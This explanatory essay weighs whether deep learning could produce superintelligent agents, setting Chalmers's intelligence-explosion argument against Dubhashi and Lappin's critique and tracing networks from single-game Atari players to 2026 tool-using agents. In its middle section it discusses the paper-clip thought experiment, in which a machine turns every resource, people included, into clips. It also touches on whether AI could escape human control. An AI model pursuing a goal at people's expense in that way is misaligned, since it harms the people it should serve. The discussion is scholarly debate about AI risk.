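# Whether task-driven deep learning could lead to superintelligent agents

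## What is the argument, and what is it an argument against?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. It would begin once AI systems could improve AI systems. Proponents disagree about when it would happen and whether it would be good or disastrous, and many critics doubt that it will happen at all.

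Most recent progress in AI has come from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting numerical weights to reduce error or increase reward. Some critics argue that deep learning produces systems tuned to particular tasks, with no general intelligence or goals of their own, and that improving such systems step by step would not turn them into the superintelligent agents that proponents describe. The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin made a short version of this argument in *AI Dangers* (2017), published in a magazine for computing professionals.

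### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a picture or a sentence as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the result on. The last layer's numbers are the output, such as a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next word. Random weights give useless output, and training searches for better ones. It starts from random values, measures the network's error with a loss function, and adjusts the weights in small steps down the slope of that function (Lappin, *The Deep Learning Revolution in AI*, 2025).

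The rule for a single step is w ← w − η · dL/dw, where w is a weight, L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a toy network predicts y = wx, where w is its only weight, and its loss is the squared error. The only training example is x = 2, y = 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope, dL/dw, is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step lowers the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. Large networks have billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for each one by working backwards from the output layer. Training sets the weights this way, without anyone choosing their values individually.

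What a network learns depends on where its error signal comes from. In supervised learning, the signal comes from labels that people write, such as "cat" for a photograph or a transcript for a recording. The loss measures the gap between the network's output and the label. Labelling is laborious, and Lappin recalls that before the internet researchers had to produce most of their data by hand, often separately for each task.

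A network can also learn by predicting one part of its data from another. A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The text contains the right answer, so no one has to label anything. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6. Pretraining, the first stage in building today's language models, repeats this exercise over very large amounts of text or other data. Engineers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for a shorter time, for a particular use.

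Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of correct answers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) write that the designer does not specify how to do the task. The system attempts the task and receives a reward signal, and the training process modifies the system to do better next time. Google DeepMind combined this method with deep networks to build a program that learned to play Atari video games and another that beat the world champion at Go. In both cases, people chose the game and decided what would count as success.

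### Narrow, general, agent, superintelligence

A system is narrow if it is competent in one domain and cannot transfer that competence to others. Domain-general intelligence is the ability to perform well, and to learn to perform well, across unrelated domains, including unfamiliar ones. A task-driven system is one that people train and use for tasks they specify, whether few or many, so it need not be narrow. A good secretary, for example, does tasks that other people specify and still has general intelligence.

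An agent perceives, chooses and acts over many steps to pursue a goal, which someone else may have set. A Go program is an agent by this definition, though its environment is limited to the game. It reads the board, picks a move, sees the reply and continues until the game ends. It lacks volitional autonomy, which is the capacity to form and revise one's own goals rather than only choose the means to goals set by others. It therefore cannot decide to pursue anything other than winning at Go.

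The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Wikipedia reports it, a superintelligence is any mind that far outperforms people at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz doesn't qualify, because it outperforms people only at chess. Bostrom's definition concerns performance and doesn't require the mind to be conscious or to choose its own purposes, so a "superintelligent agent" in the singularity debate has to meet two separate descriptions, being superintelligent and being an agent.

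### The case for a singularity

The statistician I. J. Good set out the central idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

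Good's intelligence explosion does not depend on any particular way of building the first machine. Good thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Much of his paper is a theory of how groups of brain cells might embody meaning and memory. His argument does not involve deep learning as engineers now practise it.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into an argument with numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument then runs:

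1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long, there will be AI++.

Every line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument also allows plenty of time, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. He also stipulated that intelligence here means behaviour and dispositions to behave, so the objection that machines can never really understand anything does not by itself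 challenge the conclusion.

Two arguments support the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to emulate it closely, and that a close enough emulation would be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument extrapolates from the record of AI research, which Chalmers conceded was poor. Machine learning, direct programming and artificial evolution had all gone through cycles of optimism and disappointment. Chalmers thought direct programming was unlikely to succeed, but he still listed machine learning as a possible route to AI, alongside emulation and artificial evolution.

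The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". If such a method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and extending it will yield AI+. Biological reproduction is not extendible in this sense. It produces human-level intelligences every day, but there is no obvious way to improve it so that it produces more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since copying a human brain more exactly would not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible. If a learning algorithm produced an AI, engineers could probably improve the algorithm and run it for longer, and a more intelligent system would result.

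Here the argument depends on extrapolating from a given technique. If a method is extendible, AI+ follows almost by definition, so the substantive claim is that some actual method is extendible. For machine learning, this means projecting that the technique, which has responded to improvement so far, will continue to do so past the human level. Chalmers starts from a favourable position, because his premise concerns a method that has already produced human-level AI. Anyone who expects deep learning to lead to superintelligence must also project that it will reach human-level AI from systems that fall short of it. Chalmers's first premise does not need that earlier projection, because emulation or evolution could support the premise instead.

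Chalmers foresaw two objections to the argument. Humans might sit at a peak in the space of possible minds, with no easy path to greater intelligence, or the human capacity to create intelligence might happen to stop at the human level. He found neither very plausible. Even if a method that cannot be extended produces the first AI, that AI would probably help people find a method that can.

The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is a more precise version of Good's intelligence explosion. If the first AI+ builds a significantly more intelligent successor, and each successor does the same, the series reaches superintelligence after enough generations. To argue that the series would continue, Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis.

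The argument depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, on some suitable scale, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also describes diminishing returns, where a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began, however many generations follow. Chalmers responds by narrowing the claim so that the thesis need only hold for one type of system, over enough steps to reach superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad and the computer scientist Toby Walsh are among those who have since raised objections based on diminishing returns.

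The argument need not assume general intelligence. Chalmers restates it in terms of any capacity that amplifies itself, where systems with more of the capacity are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming ability may be one such capacity. If it exploded, abilities correlated with it would rise too, though Chalmers regards the extent of those correlations as an open question. In principle, the process could begin below the human level, with a system that was good at little except improving systems like itself.

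Chalmers separates this argument from a claim about computer hardware, though readers often confuse the two. A "speed explosion" would occur if human-level AIs designed the processors they ran on. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, speed would grow without limit within four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but the process might still go a long way before reaching a physical limit. But a speed explosion requires human-level AI first, and Chalmers thought the obstacle to that was software. Nobody in 2010 had come close to finding the right algorithms, so growth in hardware was a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

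### The reply of Dubhashi and Lappin

By 2017 deep learning had become the obvious candidate for the missing algorithms. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote after a January 2015 open letter called for research on the social effects of AI. They complained that the media had inflated the letter into prophecies of doom. They granted that deep networks had dramatically improved speech recognition, visual object recognition and many other areas, and credited faster processors and large amounts of data. But they considered the jump from there to superintelligence "more than fanciful".

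Dubhashi and Lappin object partly on the grounds of hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known populariser of the singularity, had modelled the growth of AI on Moore's Law, the exponential growth in the power of computer chips. They call the analogy misplaced because chip speeds will reach physical limits and, in any case, progress in AI has not been exponential "in any meaningful sense". It comes in irregular and often unexpected spurts, as breakthroughs in science usually do. This objection counts against Kurzweil's version of the argument but not Chalmers's, since Chalmers had declined seven years earlier to rely on hardware trends.

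Their objections to deep learning itself are more specific. Almost all the recent advances had come from supervised learning with plenty of labelled examples, but most of the world's data is unlabelled. They could cite a 2015 review of deep learning by three of the field's leaders, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, in support of this. The advances had also come in narrow tasks such as image recognition, not in more general learning that requires complex reasoning. None of the algorithms improved itself recursively, as Good's argument requires. They considered learning without labels and general AI to be major open challenges still.

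They added that AI engineers mostly try to solve particular tasks, and often do so best by ignoring how the brain does them, just as engineers build jets instead of machines that fly like birds. On this account, AI is narrow partly because of what people are trying to build. They also expected little from copying the brain. Researchers had mapped essentially the whole nervous system of a nematode worm by 2006, but the map had yielded little understanding of even that simple brain. This objection bears on the emulation argument in Chalmers's first premise, so their scepticism extended beyond deep learning.

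Dubhashi and Lappin also discuss the paper-clip machine, a thought experiment they found in recent books by Bostrom and the mathematician Olle Häggström. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips gets steadily better at it, and eventually adopts the subgoal of turning every available resource, including people, into paper clips. The thought experiment is meant to show that a harmless-looking goal can become lethal in a powerful enough system. Dubhashi and Lappin do not dispute the logic. They treat the machine as a reinforcement learning system whose reward is the number of clips it makes, and reply that reinforcement learning for complex tasks was still in a "thoroughly primitive state", a view they also attribute to the DeepMind scientists and the roboticist Murray Shanahan.

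Their most general charge is that much or all of the argument for existential risk from superintelligence rests on "mere logical possibility". Superintelligent agents could evolve without contradiction, but countless other threats are possible in the same sense. A sensible response to a threat requires an estimate of its likelihood and some understanding of its mechanism. They think science can supply both for climate change and gene editing, but neither for superintelligence. They judge the probability of the singularity to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and would rather governments worried about automation, which by some estimates they cite could eliminate up to half the jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden.

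Dubhashi and Lappin say that most leading AI researchers share this judgement, but they cite no survey. Bales and colleagues report a large 2023 survey in which published AI researchers gave even odds of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. Dubhashi and Lappin may still have read their colleagues correctly in 2017, since the survey was conducted six years later and asked about such AI arriving by any route, with or without an intelligence explosion. But the survey does show that the consensus they invoked cannot safely be assumed at a later date.

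Lappin still holds the same conclusion but now describes the technology differently. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in the same year as the 2017 article. In *The Deep Learning Revolution in AI*, Lappin describes transformers' ability to apply what they have learned to new tasks and domains, with minimal additional training, as central to recent progress. Lappin also rejects the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely return their training data, since they write new computer code for difficult problems and produce novel proofs of theorems. The same article stresses that these models generate likely continuations regardless of whether they are true, and so often produce fluent fiction. Lappin's earlier paper, *Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models* (2023), had already contrasted the parrot view with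 the opposite error, the "hyperbolic" claim that such models have general intelligence and sentience.

Lappin's 2025 book *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* takes the same position on superintelligence as the 2017 article. According to the publisher's announcement, Taylor & Francis' *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, Lappin argues that fears of superintelligent machines have no basis in how current systems are engineered, and focuses instead on monopoly, disinformation, bias and lost jobs. Lappin also lectured on the book's core ideas in October 2024, under the title "Dangers Imagined and Real", which echoes the 2017 article. In the notice for that talk, Queen Mary University of London's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Lecture 2* (2024), the claim covers systems likely to emerge in the foreseeable future as well as current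 ones.

### Four premises and what they would prove

The critics' case, in its fullest form, has four premises.

1. The narrowness premise: deep learning systems are competent only at the tasks to which their makers tuned them.
2. The volition premise: these systems lack volitional autonomy, and the agents that people fear or hope for would need it.
3. The extrapolation premise: incremental improvement of such systems will not produce domain-general superintelligent agents.
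4. The loop premise: deep learning systems do not improve themselves in the way an intelligence explosion requires.

Dubhashi and Lappin state the narrowness and loop premises almost in these words. Their remark about the fanciful jump relies on the extrapolation premise, which resembles an older idea that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to the goal. The volition premise is the least explicit of the four in their article. They describe systems that pursue rewards chosen by programmers, but they do not argue that a dangerous machine would need purposes of its own, an argument that is central for other critics.

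A critic might want to conclude that superintelligence is impossible, that it is unlikely soon, or that it will not come from deep learning. The four premises do not support these conclusions equally, and as they stand, none supports the first. An argument for impossibility would have to cover every way of building a mind, for instance by showing that the brain does something no machine can do, or that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. Dubhashi and Lappin do not argue this, and they concede that superintelligence is possible when they speak of "mere logical possibility".

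The narrowness premise describes the systems that exist at a given time. At most, it supports the conclusion that superintelligent agents are unlikely soon, and only with a further assumption about how quickly systems change. It has to be rechecked as the technology changes, because a survey of networks from 2017 is not evidence about the range of tasks that networks built in 2026 can perform.

If the extrapolation premise is true, superintelligence will not come from task-driven deep learning. It could still come from brain emulation or from a method no one has thought of yet, so a critic who also wants to conclude that it won't come soon must argue that the alternatives are far off. It is also unclear what would count as the same technique. Dubhashi and Lappin quote with approval a forecast that major progress will come from systems that combine representation learning, which deep networks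 do well, with complex reasoning. If engineers built such a system by adding one ingredient at a time to deep networks, critics and proponents could disagree about whether it was a new technique or an extension of the old one.

The volition premise is that current systems have no ends of their own and that a superintelligence would need them. The argument requires both claims. If a superintelligence would not need its own ends, their absence from current systems implies nothing about superintelligence. If both claims are true, the conclusion applies only to agents: deep learning might still produce a system that outperforms people in virtually every domain and meets Bostrom's definition, but it would not be an agent of the kind that people fear or hope for. An argument for impossibility would require the much stronger claim that no machine of any design could form its own ends, and even that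 would rule out only self-directed agents.

The loop premise bears on Chalmers's third step, the amplification from AI+ to AI++. Without a self-improvement loop there is no explosion, but human engineers could still build superintelligence more slowly. So the premise supports the claim that superintelligence will not arrive suddenly, and probably not soon. The premise also covers only current systems. No deep learning system of 2017 improved itself in Good's sense, but that leaves open whether a later one could. In Chalmers's restatement of the argument, such a system would need only to be good at building its own successors, which is a lower bar than human-level general intelligence.

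## How did deep learning get from one task per network to many?

In 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin were considering two reinforcement learning systems, DeepMind's Atari player and its Go program, AlphaGo. Both used learning methods that could work on many problems, but each trained network could play only one game. Researchers later taught single networks to perform many tasks, mainly by training each network on all of its tasks together.

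### One network for each game

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described the Atari system, called a deep Q-network. It took in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and output one number for each action the game allowed. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward that will follow if the player takes action a in situation s. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each step of delay, so a point 100 steps away counted as about 0.37 of a point now.

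After each action, the game returned a reward r and a new situation s′. Training then moved Q(s, a) towards the target r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′) by reducing the squared gap between them. The target is the reward plus the network's own estimate for the best next action, discounted slightly. The network trained on random samples from a store of its past play, so that it did not learn only from the last few seconds.

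Mnih's team used the same network design and settings on 49 games. On 29 of them, the system reached more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball would destroy the bricks from behind. But the team trained a separate network for each game, each on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The human tester had practised each game for about two hours. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

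*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) called the result the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". This fairly described the algorithm, which worked on very different games without adjustment, but not any network it produced. The algorithms kept improving, and *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari set.

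AlphaGo relied more on human players. One of its networks proposed moves, another predicted the winner, and a search program used both to look ahead (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). DeepMind first used supervised learning, training the networks on 30 million moves from expert games until they could predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. The networks then improved by reinforcement learning on games they played against each other.

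At the end of 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned without human games. It started from random play and was given only the rules. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish. The same algorithm also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but DeepMind trained a separate instance for each game.

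A system could also be limited to part of a game. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's later system for the strategy game StarCraft II. At first, AlphaStar could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it already knew, whereas even weak human players can handle a new map.

### Why learning a second task erased the first

An obvious way to get one network to play several games is to train it on one after another. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) tried this with ten Atari games in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, training a network on each in turn for long periods. They counted human-level play as one point per game, for a maximum of ten. With ordinary gradient descent, the total stayed below one. The network never learned to play more than one game at a time because training on each new game overwrote the weights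 that the old one depended on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights is enough to show how learning a second task can undo the first. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 3 for the input (1, 0), and training on it moves w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at zero. Task B is to output −5 for the input (1, 1). The network outputs 3 for this input, which is 8 too high, so gradient descent lowers each weight by 4, to −1 and −4. The network now solves task B, but its output for task A has changed from 3 to −1. The weights 3 and −8 would solve both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if examples of A and B alternate during training.

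Kirkpatrick's team proposed a method for cases where the old examples are no longer available. While the network learns task B, the loss becomes

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ measures how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets the importance of the old task. In the small example, task A depends only on w₁, so the penalty holds w₁ at 3 and w₂ makes the whole correction. With this change the Atari agents did learn several games in sequence. The method has a cost, though. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that it greatly reduced forgetting on image tasks but made new learning slightly less efficient. They still called forgetting the main obstacle to learning tasks one after another.

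Mixing the tasks during training keeps a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones, and by 2015 researchers had trained single networks on several Atari games that way. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought mixing was impractical for large numbers of tasks that arrive in sequence, since the stored data would have to grow with the number of tasks. The field mostly mixed tasks anyway, by gathering enormous amounts of data in advance.

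### What a network learns by predicting text

A large collection of web pages, books and code contains examples of many tasks, such as arithmetic, translation, legal argument and recipe writing, and each training batch includes a mix of them. For all of them, the network takes in some text and predicts the next token, so engineers do not need a separate output layer or score for each skill.

Suppose a model is reading this sentence: "The twins were born in 1950 in the capital of Peru, and at the end of 1962, when they left Lima, they were twelve." Knowing which city is the capital of Peru helps the model give "Lima" a high probability after "when they left". To give "were" a higher probability than "was" after the last "they", it needs a rule of English grammar. To predict "twelve", it has to subtract 1950 from 1962.

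The loss is higher when a model lacks knowledge that would help it predict the next word. A model that predicts only that the next word is an age between one and twenty, and spreads its probability evenly, gives "twelve" a probability of 0.05 and incurs a loss of about 3.0. If it can do the subtraction and gives "twelve" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Gradient descent will therefore favour changes to the weights that help with subtraction, even though nobody made subtraction a training task. Memorising the answer to one sentence would lower the loss on that sentence just as well, but a method of subtracting works for all such sentences, and people can write them with far more combinations of dates and wording than a model will ever be trained on.

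### Learning a task from the prompt

A model trained like this can do a task from a description or a few examples in its input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, credits OpenAI's GPT-2 with showing that one language model could do several tasks without any update to its weights. In 2020, this became the main way of using the much larger GPT-3. If the prompt lists "sea: mer" and "bread: pain" and then ends with "house:", the likeliest continuation is "maison", because the examples pair English words with their French translations. Doing a task from the prompt alone, without updating the weights, is called in-context learning. Researchers call it zero-shot when the prompt only describes the task, one-shot when it includes a single example and few-shot when it includes several.

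*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports ten tests of simple arithmetic for which the model had no special training. Scores rose from zero-shot to one-shot to few-shot prompts. The model's ability varied widely between tasks that look similar to a person. On five tests of unscrambling or manipulating the letters in words, its few-shot scores ranged from under 1 per cent to 67 per cent.

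The network's weights stay fixed. The examples in the prompt change the numbers that the network computes for later tokens, and so change its predictions. Pretraining plausibly encourages this because documents contain many glossaries, tables and other repeated patterns, and a model that detects the pattern predicts the next entry better. Researchers have not settled on one explanation of how this works. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, including the idea that the network performs something like gradient descent internally as it reads.

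In-context learning made it much easier to specify a new task. In 2015, teaching a network a task took a game, a score and 38 days' worth of play, but by 2020 a short piece of text could be enough. Learning from the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting, but the model also loses what it learned once the examples leave its input.

### Gato

DeepMind extended the approach to games and robots. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. The researchers converted text, images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into one stream of tokens and trained the network to predict the text and the actions. With a single set of weights, Gato could hold a simple conversation, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real arm. It was trained on 604 tasks,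 and on more than 450 of them it scored over half as well as a system built for that task. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games.

Gato learned control tasks almost entirely by imitating specialist agents that DeepMind had trained on particular environments. Training on many kinds of task also seems to have made it less skilled at some of them. When the same researchers trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it beat the average human at 44 games. They took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. The gap could be explained by tasks competing for the same weights, but also by Atari making up only about a fifth of Gato's training data.

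Gato's skills transferred unevenly to new tasks. The network could read only 1,024 tokens at once, too few for a useful demonstration of a new control task, so the team could not rely on in-context learning. They held four tasks out of the training data and fine-tuned smaller versions of the network on demonstrations of each. Broad pretraining helped with balancing a pole and with a simulated assembly task. On a navigation task, pretraining only on data from similar environments worked as well as pretraining on all the data. On Atari boxing, a network trained from random weights did better than any pretrained one, perhaps because the game looks so different from the rest of the data.

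Gato did better with the robot arm. All of its stacking data showed red blocks going on blue ones, and the researchers wanted it to put blue on green. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, which took under three hours to record, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) used Gato's training procedure for 253 robot manipulation tasks. Fine-tuning it on a new real-world task took between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations, after which it could generate more data for its next round of training. Generalising across robots and simulated worlds remains hard, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes operating across diverse environments and tasks, some of them unseen, as a central challenge.

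### How engineers build an agent in 2026

Today's general-purpose agents start from a pretrained language model, which usually handles images as well. Pretraining gives them most of their breadth, but it only trains the model to predict text. Given a question, the pretrained model may answer it or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Instruction tuning turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. Engineers collect requests with good replies and fine-tune the model on them, usually computing the loss only on the reply. They often also have people, or other models working from written guidelines, compare pairs of replies, and then use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. The examples cover a tiny fraction of what users will ask, but the model can follow instructions well beyond them because pretraining has already given it most of the skills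 it needs.

Engineers then apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a checker scores each one. In a simple version, training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Habits that tend to lead to a pass, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, become more common.

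Finally, an ordinary computer program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a request, such as to search the web or run code. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. The record of a long job can become too long for the model's input, so the program also saves files and summaries that the model can retrieve later. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works.

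People specify something at every stage, but not the same thing.

| Stage | Where the training signal comes from | What people specify |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in existing data | The data and the prediction objective, but few individual tasks |
| Instruction tuning | Sample replies and comparisons between replies | What counts as a good reply, shown through many sample tasks |
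| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The checker's score | The kinds of problem and the test of success |
| Loop with tools and memory | None, since the weights stay fixed | The goal, the tools and the limits on their use |

DeepMind's engineers had to choose a game before training an Atari network, but the user of a 2026 agent can choose the task after training and leave the agent to work out most of the steps.

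### The claims of 2017 against these methods

Dubhashi and Lappin claimed that supervised learning lay behind almost all the recent advances. That was a reasonable summary of the field in 2017, though both of their reinforcement learning examples fit it imperfectly. The Atari networks learned from the game score without labels, and AlphaGo used human moves only for the first part of its training. AlphaZero, which used no human games, came at the end of 2017.

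The claim no longer describes how the leading systems acquire most of their abilities. Pretraining doesn't require people to label data, so the abundance of unlabelled data, which Dubhashi and Lappin saw as an obstacle, became the main resource. People still wrote most of the text, though, and instruction tuning brought back labelled examples in much smaller quantities.

Their claim about narrowness was accurate for nearly every trained network of the time, though some could play several Atari games, and Reed and colleagues mention a 2017 network trained on eight tasks involving speech, images and text. The claim was less accurate about the algorithms, which already worked across many games. In its plain sense, it is false of current systems, because one set of weights now translates, writes programs and solves mathematics problems. The two claims were also less closely connected than they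 looked in 2017. Gato's designers trained it in a purely supervised way, and it still learned hundreds of tasks, so supervision was not what had kept networks narrow.

A critic can still argue that networks trained on many tasks are narrow, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel did for the language models of mid-2023. His paper *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) calls them "closed-scope" systems, meaning that they handle a wider range of tasks than any one person but only tasks with examples on the internet, and cannot carry what they know to very different situations. On this view, training on everything at once greatly widens a system's range but does not remove this limit. Whether he is right depends on how systems perform on problems unlike any in their data, which their training methods alone cannot show. The debate has also changed since 2023, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks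 now lets a model learn from its own successful attempts as well as from solutions that people have published.

### Do people still do the hard part?

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the psychologist and data scientist Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues instead that language models succeed because people have already solved most of the problem for them. Roitblat compares the model to a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish and walks across the line. The paper calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and lists seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. It lists only one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent.

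The list mixes work that people do once per model with work that they do for every task. They choose the layers, the connections and the training procedure once per model. In 2015, those choices gave an Atari network skill at a single game, but they now give a language model skill at thousands of tasks, so people do much less of this work per task. People do not design their own brains either, and no one counts this against human intelligence.

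Counting entries also doesn't measure what each side contributed. Gradient descent sets billions of weights, and these can hold strategies that no designer supplied, such as the Breakout tunnel. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most common human chess openings without seeing a human game.

Prompts support Roitblat's argument better, because someone has to write one for each task. Roitblat cites a 2024 trial in which a language model alone appeared to diagnose patients better than doctors who had access to the same model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining its prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat reasonably objects that the trial partly measured the skill of the prompt's author. But instruction tuning reduces the dependence on that skill, and an agent that can inspect files, ask questions and try things out needs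 less of the problem laid out in advance.

Roitblat also holds that current models cannot solve "insight problems" that have no known answer. A standard example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements one by one takes a very long time, but the task is clearly impossible once someone notices that every domino covers one dark and one light square, while the missing corners have the same colour. Roitblat says that a model can repeat this solution only because people have published it. That is wrong as a general limit, because language models produce novel proofs of theorems, as Lappin acknowledges. Roitblat is right that a correct answer does not show how the model reached it, but this matters most where the answer might have been in the training data.

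Roitblat concludes from current models' dependence on people that they cannot be autonomous, escape human control or be generally intelligent. These conclusions need separate arguments, since a system can rely on people to give it tasks and still be generally intelligent, just as a secretary can.

Dependence on human judgement is hardest to remove where nobody can define success. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs a way to verify results, which exists for proofs and programs but not for many practical problems. Roitblat gives the example of Venice, where it is unclear whether to raise the city, install flood barriers or concentrate on cutting carbon emissions, and no test would show afterwards that the choice had been correct. An agent can propose ways to frame such a question, but the training signal for framing it well still comes largely from human judgement.

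## How general are current systems?

Modern training gives a single network many skills, but only tests can show how general it is. Researchers use "general" for at least three measurable properties. Breadth is the range of domains in which a system performs well. Correlation is the extent to which systems that do well in one domain also do well in others. Learning efficiency is how little practice a system needs to become good at something new. A system can learn efficiently before it has much breadth, and it can also be broad but learn inefficiently, like a person who has spent a lifetime learning forty trades and may be slow to pick up another. So the narrowness premise could fail on one measure and partly hold on another.

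### Scores across ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures breadth by giving models a battery of psychological tests, as if they were people. The abilities tested come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of test results. They fall into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scored 100 would be an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

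| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

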